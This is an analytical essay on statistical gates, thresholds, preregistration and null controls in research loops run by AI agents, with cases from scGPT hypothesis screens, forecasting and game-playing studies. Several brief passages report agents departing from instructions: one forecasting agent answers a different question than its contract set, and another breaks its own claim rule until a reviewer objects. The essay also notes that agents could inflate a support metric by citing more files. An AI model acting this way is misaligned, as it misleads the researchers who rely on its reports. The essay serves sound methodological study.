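| Correlation, random holdout | at least 0.20 | 0.236 | 0.594 |
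| Correlation, donor holdout | at least 0.20 | 0.687 | 0.596 |
| Correlation, clade holdout | at least 0.20 | 0.058 (fails) | 0.453 |

H65's donor correlation was higher on the lung panel than on either of the other panels. A loop that used only this measure would have counted the lung data as its best result. An average would also have misled, because the three lung correlations average 0.327, well above 0.20. The product rule rejects the panel because two of its conditions are zero.

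The clade score of 0.058 means that the map was almost uninformative about a lineage it had not trained on. The donor score is harder to explain, because a random holdout should usually be at least as easy as a donor holdout, since the map has normally trained on other cells from the same donors. With a small panel, the high score may be luck, or the held-out donors may have had cell types that were easy to tell apart.

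The lung map also had six dimensions instead of ten, which Kendiukhov does not explain. Having fewer dimensions probably made little difference to its trustworthiness, because a six-dimensional map on the larger panel scored 0.976, nearly as high as the ten-dimensional one.

The product rule applied within each panel, but the paper gives no rule for how many panels had to pass. If the lung panel had to pass, the claim that the map works on new data would have failed. Kendiukhov reports the failure as evidence that a strong overall correlation is not enough, and relies on the larger panel. That is reasonable given the difference in size, but the lung result still suggests that the map may not work in every tissue.

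### The lowest possible p-value

A permutation test with B shuffles calculates its p-value as:

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

where m is the number of shuffles that match or beat the real result. If none do, p is at its minimum, 1/(B + 1). A gate at 0.001 therefore needs at least 999 shuffles. With fewer, even a perfect result would fail.

Kendiukhov does not state B for the gate, but the p-values suggest that it was about 2,000. The value 0.0005, or 1/2,000, appears for H65 on the internal panel, for H65's finished map on new data, and for H38 in both internal and external tests. The correlations in these tests range from 0.50 to 0.98, but the p-value is the same, probably because no shuffle did as well as the real data in any of them. It therefore can't show which result has the strongest support.

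Some of the paper's other tests appear to have used far fewer shuffles. Four p-values from H38's control tests are 0.0732, 0.2439, 0.3659 and 0.9756, which are 3/41, 10/41, 15/41 and 40/41. These values are consistent with 40 shuffles. With that many, the lowest possible p-value is 1/41, or about 0.024, so none of these tests could have met the 0.001 threshold.

The gate is also imprecise near its threshold. With 1,999 shuffles, a result passes if at most one shuffle matches it. A result whose p-value would be 0.002 with unlimited shuffles has about a 9% chance of passing. More shuffles would reduce the imprecision but take more computing time.

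### Where thresholds come from

Kendiukhov gives no reason for choosing 0.20 as the minimum correlation. To see how strict this threshold is, suppose we pick two pairs of anchors at random and use the map to guess which pair is further apart in development. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to guessing right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. H65's score of 0.382 on new lineages corresponds to 63%, and the lung panel's donor score of 0.687 to 75%.

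The threshold therefore admits weak effects. This makes sense for a first screen, where a strict threshold could discard a real finding before anyone has looked at it closely. But the threshold is too low to show that a model contains a good map of development, and adding the p-value gate does not fix this because a weak effect can still have a low p-value.

A threshold is easier to justify if it comes from a practical requirement or a comparison with a simple method. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, used both kinds of threshold in a loop run by the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The project developed a fast way to fit maps of sea-surface temperature.

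One gate required the fast calculation to match a slow, exact one to within one part in a million, and the difference was less than three parts in a trillion. But both calculations treated the map as if its opposite edges were joined, including the top and bottom. The relative difference from a calculation that did not join the edges was 0.12 for one version of the method and 0.95 for another. Chen and colleagues report this limitation. The threshold was clear, but the gate tested whether the program solved the simplified problem, not whether the simplification suited the ocean.

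Another gate required the method's temperature forecasts to beat three simple forecasts by a statistically significant margin. The forecasts looked 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, and they failed at all four distances. The errors one month ahead show why the choice of baseline is important:

| Forecast | Error one month ahead |
|---|---|
| New method | 0.268 |
| Seasonal average | 0.773 |
| Latest temperature repeated | 0.251 |
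| Simple autoregression | 0.241 |

The new method would have looked excellent if the gate had compared it only with the seasonal average. The other two comparisons show that most of its apparent skill came from how slowly sea temperatures change.

### When an average hides the damage

Even a carefully chosen threshold can fail if the score combines cases that need separate checks. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) describe an agent that tried to improve the wildfire component of an ecosystem model. The original component predicted too much burning in regions with few fires. Lowering its predictions could correct this but make them worse in boreal forests, which do burn.

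The agent produced two similar candidates:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The aggressive candidate won on the overall score by 0.0007, a margin Srinivasan and Paragiri consider too small to distinguish from noise. It also did much more damage in the boreal regions, but this barely affected the overall score because improvements elsewhere offset it in the average.

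A separate program sent the regional results to a judge, which rejected the aggressive candidate and accepted the gentler one. The judge used the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, so a different model family can't explain the decision. Srinivasan and Paragiri attribute the decision to the judge's position outside the agent, since it had not produced the candidates and could act after the agent had stopped. An agent working alone also had instructions to check regional results but still produced a candidate that worsened results in the boreal regions.

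Their clearest evidence is this single run, and they do not report how much regional scores vary by chance. But the general problem would exist without this run, because any average can rise while an important part of it falls.

Giving each region its own gate would help, but it brings back false rejections. If a sound candidate has a 5% chance of failing each of ten gates through bad luck, and the failures are independent, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. A loop could reduce false rejections by allowing small losses, or by gating only the regions where a loss would matter most.

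The clade gate in the scGPT search has a similar weakness, because an average correlation above 0.20 can include lineages that fall below 0.20. In one follow-up test, the average clade correlation was 0.316, but the lineage of T cells and natural killer cells did worst in every configuration.

### Gates scored by a language model

Some conditions are hard to express as a calculation. Long's system, which searches for gaps in AI research and develops methods to fill them, has ten criteria:

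- **Novelty:** the gap comes from the system's own experiments; the method has a new mathematical formulation; the work offers a surprising insight.
- **Performance:** the method beats at least two published baselines; the result has p < 0.001 with at least 50 samples and three random seeds; removing any component makes it measurably worse.
- **Story:** the argument is coherent; the evidence covers several conditions and possible confounds.
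- **Compute:** others can reproduce the work; the paper states its computing needs honestly.

A program could check several of these ten criteria, such as the p-value, but in Long's experiment a language model judged all of them from a description of the method. A persuasive description could therefore pass the statistical criterion even if the statistics were wrong.

The full system's methods for five research problems met an average of 8.0 of the ten criteria with no variation, so each must have met exactly eight. All five failed under the product rule, but Long describes them as passing the gate. The system also stopped after an average of 1.4 attempts, although under the written rule it should have continued until a method met all ten criteria or it reached a fixed limit. The experiment seems to have used a looser rule. Methods written in a single attempt also met exactly eight criteria,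 so the gate could not distinguish them from the full system's.

A gate that requires at least eight of ten criteria accepts more sound methods than one that requires all ten, but also more poor ones. Suppose the criteria are independent, and a sound method has a 90% chance of meeting each one and a poor method has a 50% chance. Requiring all ten accepts 35% of sound methods and 0.1% of poor ones, while requiring at least eight accepts 93% of sound methods and 5.5% of poor ones. The looser rule might be better if people will check the results later, but passing it is weaker evidence that a method is sound.

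In Chen and colleagues' system, reviewer agents score each criterion, and a manager agent compares the scores with thresholds to decide whether the project passes. Readers can then see which criterion caused a failure, and a reviewer can't approve a project directly. But the scores are still a model's opinions rather than measurements, even though the thresholds are numerical.

### Gates that check the files

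A gate can also check whether the evidence for a claim exists without assessing its quality. *RESEARCHLOOP* (Xia and Wang, 2026) uses such gates to decide which claims may enter a paper. A person lists the files that each type of claim requires. A program then checks that the files exist, have the expected content or match a recorded hash, a short code that changes if the file changes.

A gate can require a claim to pass all of its checks or at least one. Requiring only one is much more permissive. If a worthless claim has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one.

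These gates can catch a claim about an experiment that nobody ran, but they can't determine whether an experiment supports the claim. For example, the gate for "ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims" requires a record of the experiment, a fixed baseline and a file of audit results. As printed, it checks only that these files exist, so it would pass even if the audit had found an increase in unsupported claims. The wider procedure can mark a claim as contradicted, but something other than this gate would have to detect the contradiction.

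Xia and Wang tested the system on 16 analysis tasks, running each three times. About 5% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 13% for an agent with ordinary instructions. Removing only the evidence gate raised the system's share by 5.4 percentage points. The comparison with the ordinary agent had a p-value of 0.08 when the team treated each task as one observation. An earlier test with 225 runs had found no effect from the gate.

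The measure also favours the system. A script counted a claim as supported if it referred to a file, table, metric or calculation in the project, whether or not the reference backed it up. An agent that cited more files would improve its score without making better claims. Xia and Wang acknowledge that a claim with complete references can still be scientifically weak.

In a separate test, a coding agent using the full procedure solved 24 of 50 scientific programming steps, compared with 7 without it, according to the benchmark's official tests. This is some evidence of a wider benefit, but each version ran only once. The team also did not test the procedure without its gates, so the improvement may have come from other parts of it.

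### What happens after a failure

The simplest response to a failed gate is to try again. H38 lost to its baseline by 0.091 in version 4 and beat it by 0.006 in version 11, after changes that included more varied training data. Kendiukhov did not train on the external data but tested successive versions on it, so by the final pass it was no longer a true holdout.

Other loops limit the number of retries and then change direction. In Chen and colleagues' project, the proposal went through three rounds of criticism without fully satisfying the novelty criteria. It then failed the formal hypothesis gate twice, reaching the retry limit. The manager sent the project back to the literature review, where agents added 15 citations that they had checked online. The project then passed the hypothesis gate. The pass alone doesn't show whether the extra reading produced a better hypothesis or helped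 the agent present much the same idea more convincingly.

Going back also means discarding work that depends on the failed stage. This system's manager deletes intermediate files that are no longer valid and replaces the later tasks. Otherwise, the executor might combine a new hypothesis with results from the old one.

Long's system changes direction after every failure. It reconsiders whether it has identified the right cause of the problem, searched the right scientific fields and chosen the right problem. It also records the fields and methods it has tried so that it doesn't repeat them.

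A gate can also keep a search going when the agent would otherwise stop. In one of Srinivasan and Paragiri's runs, the outside program rejected an apparently finished project and made the agent try more combinations. None was good enough, and the run ended with the original model still in place.

Finally, a loop can stop without a positive result. If a project in Chen and colleagues' system runs out of attempts, the manager marks it as blocked, even if every task is complete. In a separate run of the system, the gates halted work on a new method that ran at about one-seventh the speed of the existing one and, on the full problem, needed more memory than the computer allowed.

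## How gates are fixed in advance

A threshold of 0.20 means little if someone chose it after seeing a score of 0.21. Researchers usually say they set their gates beforehand, but outsiders can check some of these claims much better than others.

### Levels of commitment

The table lists five ways to fix a gate, from weakest to strongest.

| Form of commitment | What an outsider can check | What the researcher could still do |
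|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the agent's instructions | The wording, if the file is public | Edit the file after seeing results |
| File committed to version control | The recorded order of changes | Set a false date or rewrite the history |
| Hash of the file | That the plan matches the hash | Compute the hash after seeing results |
| Independent timestamp | That the plan existed by a certain time | Timestamp several plans and reveal one |
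| Public registry | The plan and its date | Look at the data before registering |

Version control software such as Git saves successive versions of a project, each called a commit. A commit's date comes from the researcher's own computer, so it is weak evidence unless the commit also reached an outside server before the experiment. For each model it tested, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, put the plan, the untouched test data and the targets in one commit and uploaded it to an outside server before running the test.

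*LuthorSQL* (2026), which presents a model that turns questions into database queries, relies on private files and acknowledges that the commit times are its authors' own records. One plan entered the repository in the same commit as its results, so the record can't show which came first. *Knowing the Store* (2026) dates its plans only by days since the first one, which gives readers their order but no calendar dates.

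### What a hash proves

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A researcher can therefore publish the hash of a plan today and the plan itself next year, and anyone can confirm that the plan has not changed.

The hash contains no date, so if it first appears in the finished paper, the researcher could have computed it just before publication. A timestamping service solves this by recording when it received the hash, without needing access to the plan.

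Even a timestamped hash does not show that the researcher followed the plan, had not seen the data, or had only one plan. Suppose a loop is about to test ten hypotheses, each of which will pass or fail, so there are 1,024 possible sets of outcomes. An agent could quickly write and timestamp a plan for each set, and one of the plans would predict every outcome correctly. Only a complete list of the plans would expose this.

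A hash can also control access to data. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of AI trading decisions, one hash covers the plan, the configuration files and the analysis code. The lock on the 2026 prices checks this hash, and a log records every time a program reads the prices. Because the team controls the lock, the lock protects more against mistakes and careless agents than against fraud.

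### Where the scGPT search stands

The scGPT search ranks lowest on this scale because Kendiukhov gives no date, hash or registry entry for the thresholds. If the iteration logs contain a dated file with the gates, the search would move up to the second level.

When the gates were set matters little for the verdicts on H65, the blood-development hypothesis. On unseen lineages, H65 failed on the lung panel and passed on the other two, and any threshold between 0.06 and 0.38 would have given the same verdicts. The timing could matter more for the dozens of rejected branches, because some may have scored just below a threshold.

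### One procedure from plan to paper

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap of Distilled Deciders* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed procedure. The team trained a small neural network to play the shooting game Doom by imitating a scripted player, the "teacher". The network hit fewer of its shots than the teacher, and the team wanted to know how much of the gap came from late decisions rather than bad ones. AI agents proposed designs, wrote scripts, launched runs and drafted analyses, while people reviewed each design and result.

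One study tested whether retraining the network on situations from its own games would help. It went as follows:

1. The team wrote a plan with numerical verdicts. Retraining would fail if the 95% interval for the gain in accuracy included zero or lay below it. A strong success required a clear gain, a remaining gap of at most 2 percentage points to an equally delayed teacher, and clear evidence that this gap was smaller than the loss from delay. Any other outcome was a partial success.
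2. A script recorded hashes of the plan, the program that runs the games, the analysis script and the network's weights.
3. The team opened the random seeds, which are numbers that determine what happens in each game. Seeds used for design or training were off limits.
4. Before reading the results, the analysis script had to pass a test on made-up data. It had to find an effect in the positive controls, which contained one, and none in the negative controls.
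5. The script calculated the verdict from the game logs, and another program checked every number in the paper against those logs.

Retraining raised accuracy by 4.1 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 5.9, and left a gap of 4.5 points, so the verdict was a partial success. The plan specified an interval based on variation between games. An interval based on variation between runs went from −0.4 to 8.8 and would have meant failure. If the team had chosen between the two intervals after seeing the results, it could have picked the verdict it preferred.

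Seeds are easier to peek at than most test data, because anyone who knows a seed can generate its game. A hash can't show that nobody generated the games before the freeze. The team could have prevented this by deriving the seeds from a public lottery draw held after the freeze.

A program for replaying recorded games passed its self-test despite a serious error, because the test compared it with another program that used the same wrong timing rule. The plan also required the replay to reproduce the shots, hits and kills in at least 90% of the recorded games. The program did this for none of the 150 games, and the team did not use its results as evidence.

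Shin and colleagues list all 28 of their studies, including those that failed. They withdrew two because of an outside service's terms of use, although they had committed in their plans to report the results whatever they were. One of the two had already produced 1,500 games. The list records the withdrawal as a deviation, but a hash could not have forced the team to publish the results.

The paper prints only the first 12 digits of each hash. Someone who prepared two plans together could make those digits match after about 20 million attempts, which an ordinary computer can do in a minute or less. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but printing all 64 digits would rule it out. The lack of independent timestamps is a bigger weakness. The team also planned to release the plans and logs only on publication, and until then most readers have nothing to compare with the hashes.

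### The longevity-model studies

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran four preregistered studies to test whether automated searches for better harnesses produce real improvements. A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and the program that reads its answers. The studies began with a language model tuned on data about ageing.

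They report freezing the first plan at 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026, but disclose that the record is in a private repository and that nobody independently timestamped it. This makes the reported time hard to verify.

Xu and Chen are more open than most about what they had already seen. Before the first freeze, a pilot had shown the likely direction of two of the four hypotheses, and they had twice changed which tests counted as primary for one hypothesis. In the fourth study, the pilot's rules prohibited using its results to change the hypotheses, but they added a hypothesis anyway and recorded the change.

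The researchers registered the fourth study with the Open Science Framework four minutes before freezing the plan in their own repository. It is the only one of the four studies with an outside record of the plan's date, and it ended without any confirmatory claims. The plan required them to commit a hash of each request's text before the first replication call. Their program saved the hashes locally, but they did not commit them in time.

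Xu and Chen initially described this as a harmless change. After they read the results, a review by OpenAI's Codex pointed out that any deviation made every claim merely descriptive under their own rules. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but five claims that had met their criteria no longer counted as meeting them.

The rule should not have treated every deviation the same way, since saving a record in the wrong place does far less harm than changing an outcome measure. But they could not relax it after seeing which claims would benefit. A better plan would have specified which deviations disqualify a claim and which only need reporting.

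Freezing a plan also preserves any mistakes in it. In the search that led to these studies, the program sent the model the correct answer along with each question. A replication on new questions could not reveal this error because it used the same program.

### What to freeze when the researcher is a program

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a preregistration template for studies in which AI agents take the place of human participants. To show why one is needed, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. The versions varied the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion.

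Most of the template also suits a loop in which agents do the research. A plan for such a loop should fix at least:

- **Model version:** the exact version of both the executor and the reviewer, with the access date or a hash of the weights.
- **Prompts:** the full text, including the reviewer's instructions.
- **Budget:** the limits on tokens, time and number of experiments.
- **Retries:** when the loop may restart a failed run. In one of Xu and Chen's studies, a restarted search drew new proposals and could therefore end with a different harness.
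- **Stopping rule:** whether the loop runs a fixed number of experiments or continues until something passes, which will eventually happen by chance.
- **Exclusions:** what happens to crashes, refusals and answers that a program can't read.

Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. Trying fifteen prompts is often legitimate, but researchers may have chosen the one they registered because it gave the result they expected.

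### Thousands of hypotheses

A loop can generate too many hypotheses overnight for people to fill in a registry form for each one, so they can register the procedure instead. The registered procedure includes the data, the gates, the maximum number of attempts and the correction for multiple tests. The same rules then apply to every hypothesis, whoever or whatever proposed it.

The agent can also write down a prediction before each experiment, as it did on the unchangeable experiment cards described earlier. This helps only if the log is complete and something enforces the prediction. In run 018, for example, the agent broke its own rule about qualifying a claim until a reviewer objected.

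The strongest evidence comes from letting the loop explore freely, then registering a single test of each surviving candidate on new data. This takes more resources but far fewer registrations.

### Amendments and earlier contact with the data

Long projects often need amendments because software breaks. An amendment should be judged by what the researchers had seen when they made it. In Xu and Chen's third study, a safety check wrongly halted a search because a candidate prompt contained the words "Answer: Yes/No". The researchers narrowed the check before making any replication or test calls, so the test results could not have influenced the decision.

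Shin and colleagues twice revised a gate after failing it. The gate tested a new program for reproducing the timing of recorded games. At first it required an exact match on six counts in at least 85% of games. The third version was more lenient about when a game ended, and the program passed it in all 75 games. Each version used new seeds, so the last was a fair test of the revised rule. Readers still need to know that this was the third attempt, and the team's list of studies shows that it was.

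Earlier contact with the data can also shape the original plan. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists what its authors had seen before registering. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* used results from earlier models to set pass marks for later ones, which is reasonable but makes the later tests less independent of the earlier ones.

A file lock cannot remove what a language model may have learned about a dataset during training. The training data for the agents in the scGPT search probably included the standard tree of blood development, and it may have included published findings from Tabula Sapiens, the cell atlas that the search used. An agent can then "predict" a result that was already in its training data.

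The safest remedy is to use data created after the model's training ended. Xu and Chen used prediction-market questions written after their models' knowledge cutoffs. However, they downloaded the text after the answers were known, so later edits may have left hints about them. They cite a study in which Thomas and others tested their claims on the first suitable model released after the plan, so the release date helps to show that the plan came first.

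### The Philadelphia Fed protocol

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Minchul Shin, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 2026) adapts Karpathy's autoresearch to make an agent's search easier to check. It keeps the locked scoring program, the single editable script and the log of every attempt, and turns the instructions into a written contract that states the goal, rules and budget.

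The agent records each score before deciding whether to keep the change, so an interruption at that point can't erase a failed attempt. The main addition is a holdout, which stays out of the agent's workspace until the researcher scores it once after the search.

Minchul Shin tested the protocol on the problem of combining 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth, where a simple average is hard to beat. An existing method drops some forecasters and moves the others' weights closer to equal, but nobody had a good rule for tuning it in real time. Claude Opus 4.6 searched for one in three separate runs, using data up to 2016. Shin assembled the 2017–2025 holdout only after the searches had ended.

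The table shows each final method's forecast error relative to that of the simple average, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

| Run | Experiments | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three runs looked successful on the search data, but Run 3 did worse than the simple average on the holdout, even though it had beaten Run 1 during the search. The results for Runs 1 and 2 are promising but uncertain. The holdout has only 36 quarters, and the p-values for beating the simple average were 0.177 for Run 1 and 0.127 for Run 2.

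According to the log, the agent's work drifted from its instructions. The contract prohibited combining the method with others, but also encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. In Run 2, the agent stopped tuning the original method. Instead, it ranked forecasters by their recent errors and then adjusted the forecast to offset its latest error. The relative error on the holdout was 0.811 with this adjustment and 0.990 without it. The agent may have found a better way to forecast growth, but it did not answer the question in the contract.

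The budget was also loosely enforced. Each run was supposed to stop after about 200 experiments, but the controlling program then only blocked new sessions, so a session already in progress could continue.

Outsiders can read the logs and the final scripts, but the public archive lacks the full code history, so they can't rerun every discarded attempt. They also have to trust that the author scored the holdout only once. Although the holdout was never in the workspace, Claude may have learned about post-2016 economic growth during training. Minchul Shin therefore calls the holdout results a guardrail rather than proof. Since the final methods are public, anyone can test them on growth figures from late 2026 onwards, which neither the model nor the author could have seen.

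## Confounds and null controls

Fixing a gate in advance stops anyone from moving it later, but it rules out only the explanations it was designed to test. In the scGPT search, H38, a hypothesis about communication between cells, easily passed the blocked permutation test on its first external dataset. Another control replaced the known pairs of interacting genes behind the hypothesis with random pairs the same number of steps apart in the interaction network. About 14 of the 40 random sets gave a correlation at least as high as the real one, for a p-value of 0.37. Chance could not explain the correlation, but the correlation hardly depended on which genes actually interact. The paper reports no rerun of this control on the later version of H38 that passed.

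### The 141-hypothesis screen

In the 141-hypothesis screen, which came out a month before the scGPT search, Kendiukhov used five kinds of null control and recorded how many hypotheses survived them.

Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The screen tested whether scGPT's internal arrangement of genes reflects these relationships. A program ran cells from Tabula Sapiens through scGPT and averaged each gene's internal numbers over the cells, which gave every gene one point in each of the model's 12 layers. Databases of known regulatory pairs supplied the correct answers.

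Over 52 productive iterations, the brainstormer proposed hypotheses for the executor to test about the shape of the gene arrangement (such as whether it contains loops), clusters of genes, and whether Geneformer, another cell model, arranges genes similarly. The brainstormer also built on its successes. H70, a measure of curvature based on triangles of neighbouring genes, did so well that nearly every later hypothesis had to improve on it.

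Most tests evaluated how well a measure separates regulatory pairs of genes from other pairs. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the measure ranks a random regulatory pair above a random non-regulatory one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the screen's results are improvements over a simpler measure. An improvement of 0.08 means about eight more correct rankings per hundred.

The executor used three datasets, one from immune tissue and two from lung. It split the genes in two ways, holding out either the transcription factors or their targets for the test. This made six groups, and a result counted as robust only if it held in all of them. To pass in a group, the improvement had to exceed the 95th percentile of improvements from a null model. Kendiukhov calls the difference between the improvement and that percentile the "null gap".

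### Five controls, from weakest to strictest

The weakest control shuffles the features. Each gene's point is a list of numbers, and a program separately shuffles the numbers at each position across genes, so one gene's first number ends up beside another gene's second. This destroys any structure in the arrangement, so beating the control shows only that the original points have some structure, as most real data do. The loops in scGPT's arrangement beat this control in 11 of 12 layers for the first lung dataset and in all 12 for the other two datasets. With only 20 to 24 shuffles per condition, the 95th percentile of the shuffled results also depends heavily on the one or two highest values.

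Label permutation keeps the arrangement fixed and shuffles which pairs of genes count as regulatory, like freely shuffling the labels of all 40 bean plants. A measure that does better with the real labels than with shuffled ones has some relation to regulation as labeled, but a confound could be the reason.

Degree-preserving rewiring starts with a network that links each gene to its nearest neighbours, typically 12. Some genes are hubs with many links, and a measure might do well just by detecting them. To control for this, a program swaps links while keeping each gene's number of links the same. For example, the links A–B and C–D might become A–D and C–B.

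The loops did not stand out from those in the rewired networks in any of 24 tests. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. The result seems to suggest the opposite, because rewiring changed which genes were neighbours and the real network's loops still did not stand out. Random networks also tend to contain many loops, so the real network's loops may be unlikely to stand out in this comparison whatever the model has learned.

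The coexpression-matched control is a blocked permutation test. Two genes are coexpressed if their activity tends to rise and fall together from cell to cell. A program sorts the gene pairs into five levels of coexpression and five levels of connectedness, then shuffles the regulatory labels only within each of the 25 combinations. A measure that works only because it detects coexpression should fail this test, because it should score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

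The strictest control requires the real result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null model. It is stricter only because most hypotheses had previously faced just some of the controls. A confound that none of the null models includes would still go undetected.

### How many hypotheses survived

| Stage | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|
| Tested | 141 |
| Positive at least in direction | about 40 |
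| Passed their main null control | about 27 |
| Passed the strictest audit | fewer than 15 |

If the loop had stopped at each hypothesis's main control, it would have reported about 27 findings, and roughly half of them would have failed the audit. The paper does not list the survivors. Some of the rejected hypotheses may be true, since the databases are incomplete and a real regulatory pair missing from them counts as a wrong answer.

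Kendiukhov classifies at least 15 hypotheses as having large raw effects (above 0.03) but failing under strict controls. The clearest case is H95 and H97, two hypotheses about "bridge curvature". All 24 of their test runs showed an improvement, and the average was 0.079, three times the improvement that made H70 the standard for later hypotheses. But the null gap was not positive in any of the six groups.

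All 24 rows were positive, but they shared a model, a cell atlas and the same databases, so a confound could have raised all of them together. The probability of 24 positive results would be about one in 17 million only if each row were an independent fair coin toss. The null models, which contained no real effect, produced improvements of a similar size often enough to explain the result. A gate that required only a large improvement and agreement across every repeat would have passed bridge curvature easily.

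### When more biology weakens the evidence

The screen's strongest finding, H123, used TRRUST, a database that records whether a transcription factor activates or represses each of its targets. H123 tested whether these labels match the way genes cluster inside scGPT. It improved on H70 by 0.094, and the null gap was positive in all 22 test rows.

The loop then tried to strengthen this result by adding more biological information:

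| Hypothesis | Information added | Groups that passed |
|---|---|---|
| H123 | none | all |
| H124 | known protein interactions | fewer than half |
| H127 | membership of the same functional category | 2 of 9 |
| H130 | degree of similarity between categories | 0 of 9 |
| H138 | further features from the category system | 0 of 9 |

Over this sequence, the raw improvement rose from 0.094 to 0.134. An executor that kept every change that raised the score would have accepted the additions and ended up with a result that no longer passed in any group.

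Kendiukhov attributes this to overlap between the added information and what the null models left intact. In an invented example, the real data improve the score by 0.09 and the null model's 95th percentile is 0.05, which leaves a gap of 0.04. New annotations then raise the real improvement to 0.13 and the null model's 95th percentile to 0.14, so the real improvement no longer exceeds it.

Such an overlap is likely because biological databases favour well-studied genes. Two well-studied genes are more likely to have a recorded interaction, to share a category and to appear in the answer key. A classifier can learn this pattern from the databases alone, and shuffling the part that comes from scGPT does not remove it.

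H123 has a milder form of the same problem. TRRUST was one source of the screen's answer key, so also using it for the features may have inflated the raw effect. One of H123's controls addressed this by shuffling the signs while keeping each transcription factor's identity. The finding therefore depends on the signs as well as on which genes the database covers, but it still combines scGPT's geometry with outside knowledge.

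### Genes that are active together

Coexpression is the most important confound in the screen. For example, young red blood cells express both a haemoglobin gene and the transcription factor that switches it on. scGPT learned to predict some genes' activity from that of others, so its training favoured similar representations for genes that are active together. The distance between two genes' representations can therefore help predict regulation even if the model has learned only which genes are active together.

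Kendiukhov tested this with diffusion distance, which measures how easily a random walk along the network gets from one gene to another. It improved on straight-line distance by 0.017. Against the coexpression-matched control, the improvement shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

The remaining 0.008 may overstate or understate what scGPT has learned about regulation. Pairs within each of the five coexpression levels still differ in coexpression, so some of the confound may remain. But regulation also causes coexpression, because a transcription factor that switches on a gene makes the two active together. Matching on coexpression can therefore remove part of a real regulatory signal.

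*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), an earlier audit, found a larger effect in regulatory links read from the models' attention heads. Adjusting for gene expression lowered these links' AUROC for known regulation from 0.66 to 0.54, removing about three-quarters of the signal above chance. The AUROC of links based on plain correlations between genes fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

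The same audit compared Geneformer's attention with a very simple baseline at predicting which genes change their activity when researchers suppress another gene. Attention scored about 0.70, which would look useful without the baseline. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies, without any model, scored 0.88. Adding attention to such simple gene statistics did not improve the prediction.

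Kendiukhov considers agreement between scGPT and Geneformer the best evidence that the geometry in the 141-hypothesis screen is real. After alignment, the main axes of the two models' gene arrangements had an average correlation of 0.80. This makes it unlikely that the structure is a quirk of one model, but it does not rule out coexpression, because both models were trained on data from human cells and could have learned the same patterns of which genes are active together.

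### Why the signal is strongest in immune tissue

In the strictest audit, results exceeded the highest null threshold by an average of 0.012 in immune tissue, but fell short by 0.008 in lung and 0.023 in the second lung dataset. Three earlier hypotheses, H31, H48 and H62, had also held up only in immune tissue.

Kendiukhov offers two explanations, which could both be true. Immune cells have unusually distinct regulatory programs, such as separate ones for T cells and B cells, and these may leave a clearer pattern in the model. Researchers have also studied immune regulation more thoroughly, so the databases contain more of the right answers. In that case, scGPT could represent lung genes just as well and still score worse. It would help to delete entries for immune genes at random until the databases covered them no better than lung genes. If the immune signal then disappeared, the databases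 would be the more likely cause.

H65, the blood-development hypothesis, also passed on its immune panel and failed on its lung panel. The lung panel was small, and H65 compared cell types rather than genes, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

### What H66 shows

H66, which had a different target from H65, failed in the same pipeline, so the pipeline does not pass everything, as it might if the test answers had leaked into the features. There was already little reason to suspect that it passed everything, though, because the reviewer had rejected dozens of other branches.

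H66 can't rule out a confound that affects only H65. In the bean example, suppose soil had no effect on insects, and the executor ran the same script to test whether wide-leaved plants have more insect bites. That test would fail, but soil would still explain the result for yield.

The most likely confound for H65 is similarity in gene activity, because cells that are close together in development tend to use similar genes. A method that measured only this similarity could pass with a developmental target and fail with an unrelated one, regardless of what scGPT had learned. A more informative control for H65 would have kept the developmental target and replaced scGPT.

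### Adjusting for donor and tissue

The scGPT paper does adjust for two confounds, donor and tissue. It gives the correlation between predicted and developmental distances on the larger panel of 616 anchors, before and after removing their influence:

| Version of the map | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on anchors | 0.607 | 0.605 |
| Trained on individual cells | 0.614 | 0.612 |
| Hybrid of the two | 0.634 | 0.632 |
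| Features from one attention head | 0.636 | 0.634 |

Donor and tissue explain almost none of the match, which is good evidence that the map does not reflect differences between people or organs. But adjusting for donor and tissue does not remove similarity in gene activity, because a monocyte resembles a macrophage even within a single donor and tissue. The paper reports no equivalent of the coexpression-matched control, which halved the effect of diffusion distance in the earlier screen.

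### Training on the answer

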